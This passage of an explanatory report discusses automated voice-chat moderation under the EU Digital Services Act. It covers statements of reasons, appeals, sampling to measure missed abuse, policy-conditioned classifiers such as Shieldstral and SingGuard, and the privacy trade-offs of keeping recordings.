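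A week without voice chat is one of these restrictions because it suspends part of the service, but an on-screen warning is not. A platform might argue that the article doesn't cover live speech, because the platform doesn't store it at the user's request. Roblox's *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report* includes voice chat in its description of content moderation, but the reporting rules also cover services that don't store content.

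If the article does apply, much of the statement would be the same under every design. The platform would state the length of the suspension, the use of automation and the way to appeal. The facts and the explanation would differ:

| Design | Facts it can give the player | Explanation it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The quoted words and when the player said them | The words match the category for threats |
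| Native classifier with scores | The time of the clip, and the recording if the platform kept it | The clip scored highly for threats |
| Native model with written reasons | The same, with a description of the voice | The words and tone were menacing, if the written reasons are reliable |
| Hybrid | The quoted words and any sound that a rule used | The words and the sound together met a rule |

The cascade makes it easiest to write a specific statement automatically. But if the player replies that the quoted words were an offer of a lift, a reviewer needs the recording or the rest of the conversation to check.

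Article 17 requires platforms to explain why the content broke a rule, but not to describe the model's calculations. A platform with a native classifier could therefore have a moderator listen to the clip and write the reasons. This is realistic for account bans but much less so for short automatic suspensions on a platform with millions of users.

In practice, some statements of reasons contain very little explanation. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) shows one that Roblox submitted in July 2026 after restricting a developer tool under its rule against terrorism and violent extremism. The decision was fully automated. The explanation, that the content "was found to be in violation of Roblox Terms of Use", only repeats the conclusion. The creator may have received more detail, because the Commission's public database must not contain personal data.

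### Contesting a decision

In its voice notifications, Roblox tells players which policy they broke and lets them appeal. But according to Roblox's *Policies & Procedures Governing Content Moderation*, an appeal may not be "readily applicable" to a 20-minute timeout that has already ended. An appeal could still matter, because an incorrect timeout that stays on the player's record could contribute to a longer suspension later.

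Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body at little or no cost. The body normally has to decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses.

The target of the speech may want to appeal too. People who report illegal content through Roblox's EU form can challenge the company's decision on their report. Suppose a victim reports someone for saying "I know where you live" in a menacing voice, and the platform takes no action. A reviewer who has only the transcript will see the same harmless words as before. The victim's appeal therefore depends on the recording even more than the speaker's does.

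### Testing the whole system

Appeals can reveal individual mistakes, but they are a poor measure of the overall error rate. Suppose a platform penalises 1,000 players, 100 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly penalised players and 5% of the others appeal, the platform receives 75 appeals. A perfect review would reverse 30 of them, or 40%, although only 10% of the penalties were wrong.

Changes over time are more informative. A sudden rise in enforcement may mean that users are breaking the rules more often or that the software is flagging more harmless content. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* suggests using both the number of appeals and their success rate to help tell these apart. However, penalised players have no reason to report abuse that the system missed.

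To measure missed abuse, the platform has to check clips that the system passed. In the first section's example, the classifier missed 400 harmful clips and passed 98,410 clips in total. Moderators would need to check about 2,460 random passed clips to find ten of the missed ones. At up to 15 seconds each, that is at most about ten hours of listening. Reading transcripts would be quicker, but the moderators would overlook threats that depend on tone, so a cascade tested this way would look better than it is.

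Published figures rarely allow such a test. Unity's *Digital Services Act* report, for example, gives a "possible rate of error" of 6.9% for automated moderation. Readers can't tell from this single figure whether the system makes more mistakes on speech than on text, or on one accent than on another. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of the EU's database of moderation decisions, points out that platforms don't have to report the language of the content. Researchers therefore can't reliably use the database to check for the differences between languages that Roblox's own results show.

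### Changing the rules without retraining

Operators can make some policy changes without a new model. Roblox merged its harassment and hate speech rules into one in February 2026, according to its *2025 EU DSA Transparency Report*. If a classifier already gives separate scores for bullying and discrimination, the operator can flag a clip under the merged rule whenever either score reaches its old threshold. With a system like AudioGuard, the operator can also change how rules combine the scores.

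Splitting a category is harder. If the platform decides to ban threats but allow friendly insults, a single bullying score can't separate them. The platform would have to label new examples and retrain the classifier, or use one that takes the written policy as input.

Mistral released a classifier of the second kind, Shieldstral, in August 2026. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images or both. The operator gives it an instruction setting the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content. As with ShieldGemma 2, the software computes a score from how strongly the model's output favours "yes" over "no". By default, a score above 0.5 counts as a violation. The operator changes the policy by rewriting the question.

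It is hard to get the model to answer the question it receives instead of a general one about whether the content is bad. Calvi and colleagues therefore trained it on the same content with different questions. For example, a message about setting a house on fire would get "yes" for physical violence and "no" for a related category it did not violate. They used about 54 million training examples.

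They then tested Shieldstral on 52 specific categories of harm that they had designed separately from the training categories. Its F1 score was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model nearly seven times as large that reasons before it answers. The test categories overlapped somewhat with the training data, where 10 of their 12 broad groups had a loose counterpart.

Such scores need to be compared with a baseline. In the validation set the team used to compare versions of the model, about 62% of examples were violations, so a model that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 77%. A version of Shieldstral trained only on public data scored 61% on this set, and the final version scored 89%. The test set may have a different proportion of violations.

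These tests of unfamiliar policies used only text. On three standard image benchmarks, Shieldstral averaged 83.8%, ahead of OmniGuard's 77.6%, but those benchmarks don't show how well it adapts to a new rule about images. Its training treated an image with text as unsafe only if one of the two was unsafe by itself, which prepares it poorly for the wheelie-bin meme, where the harm comes from the combination.

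Shieldstral gives no reason for its answer. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, recommends asking about one rule at a time. An operator that does this at least knows which rule produced a "yes", but checking ten rules takes ten runs. The operator can instead list several categories in the instruction and ask whether the content is unsafe, but then a "yes" does not identify the rule.

SingGuard, released in June 2026, takes a list of rules along with the user's text, any images and, if needed, an assistant's reply. In its longer mode, it marks each rule as broken, not broken or not applicable, and its final answer names the broken rule. Its developers trained it on the same content under different rules, so an item could change from unsafe to safe when they added an exemption.

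They tested it on four kinds of policy change, with 500 examples of each. The table gives accuracy for SingGuard's longer mode and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model:

| Effect of the new policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content is banned under a new rule instead of the old one | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Harmless content remains allowed | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Previously banned content becomes allowed | 73.8% | 72.2% |
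| Previously allowed content becomes banned | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

SingGuard followed the new rules better on average than the general model, but it missed 43% of newly banned content and was slightly worse at allowing newly permitted content. A larger general model with 32 billion parameters averaged 70.9%. An operator can therefore introduce a rule in minutes but still needs to test it on labelled examples before using it to impose penalties.

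People also have to understand the rule. Roblox gives the same examples to several moderators and treats agreement below 80% as a sign that the policy or training may be confusing. If moderators can't agree on when "I know where you live" is a threat, rewriting the prompt won't give the model a clear standard to follow.

Neither Shieldstral nor SingGuard accepts audio. Either could classify the transcripts in a speech cascade, which would let the operator edit the rules, but the transcripts would still omit the speaker's tone. OmniGuard accepts both audio and written guidelines, but it is a doubtful replacement because its results on real toxic speech are weak.

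Easily edited rules create a record-keeping problem for appeals. A player may appeal a decision five months later, after the policy has changed several times. The platform should store the exact policy wording, the model version and the threshold with each decision. Otherwise, a reviewer could rerun the clip, get a different answer and not know whether the original decision was wrong or the rules had changed.

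### The privacy cost of keeping evidence

To have better evidence for appeals, platforms need to keep more of what people said. A user in the EU can complain six months after a decision, and an outside body may then take another three to six months. To cover the whole process, a platform might have to keep a recording for about a year. EU data protection law, which the Digital Services Act leaves in force, requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

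A recording is the most useful record in a dispute but also the most intrusive, because it can identify the speaker by voice and may include relatives or friends who never agreed to the platform's terms. A transcript removes the voice but keeps any names, addresses and secrets people mentioned. It is much easier to search, which helps moderators but would also help a dishonest employee or a thief.

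A platform needs to keep only some of its audio. Roblox carries an average of 1.1 million hours of voice chat a day. At the flag rate in the worked example, about 1.6%, it would keep 17,500 hours of each day's audio for appeals. The random sample for measuring missed abuse would add only about ten hours. The platform would also need to hold the rest for a few hours or days before deleting it, so that a victim could report a threat that the classifier had missed.

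A company that uses an outside moderation service may create a second copy of the evidence, with its own deletion date and risk of theft. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that operators have to run the model themselves, so they don't need to send users' messages to Mistral.

Traits that software infers from a voice, such as those Modulate stores, are harder to justify keeping. If a rule blocks sexual talk in what seems to be a child's voice, the decision depends partly on the speaker's estimated age. An adult with a high voice can contest that estimate only if the platform discloses it and keeps it until the appeal ends. But a platform has no such reason to keep estimates that played no part in a decision.

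A platform may also have a better source of age information than the voice. Roblox told Ofcom, the UK regulator, that since January 2026 all users have had to complete a facial age check before they can chat. In a test of the age estimation models, the average error for under-18s was 1.4 years. A facial check reduces the need to guess age from speech, but it requires an image of the user's face, which is also sensitive. The Digital Services Act's rules on protecting minors do not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a child.
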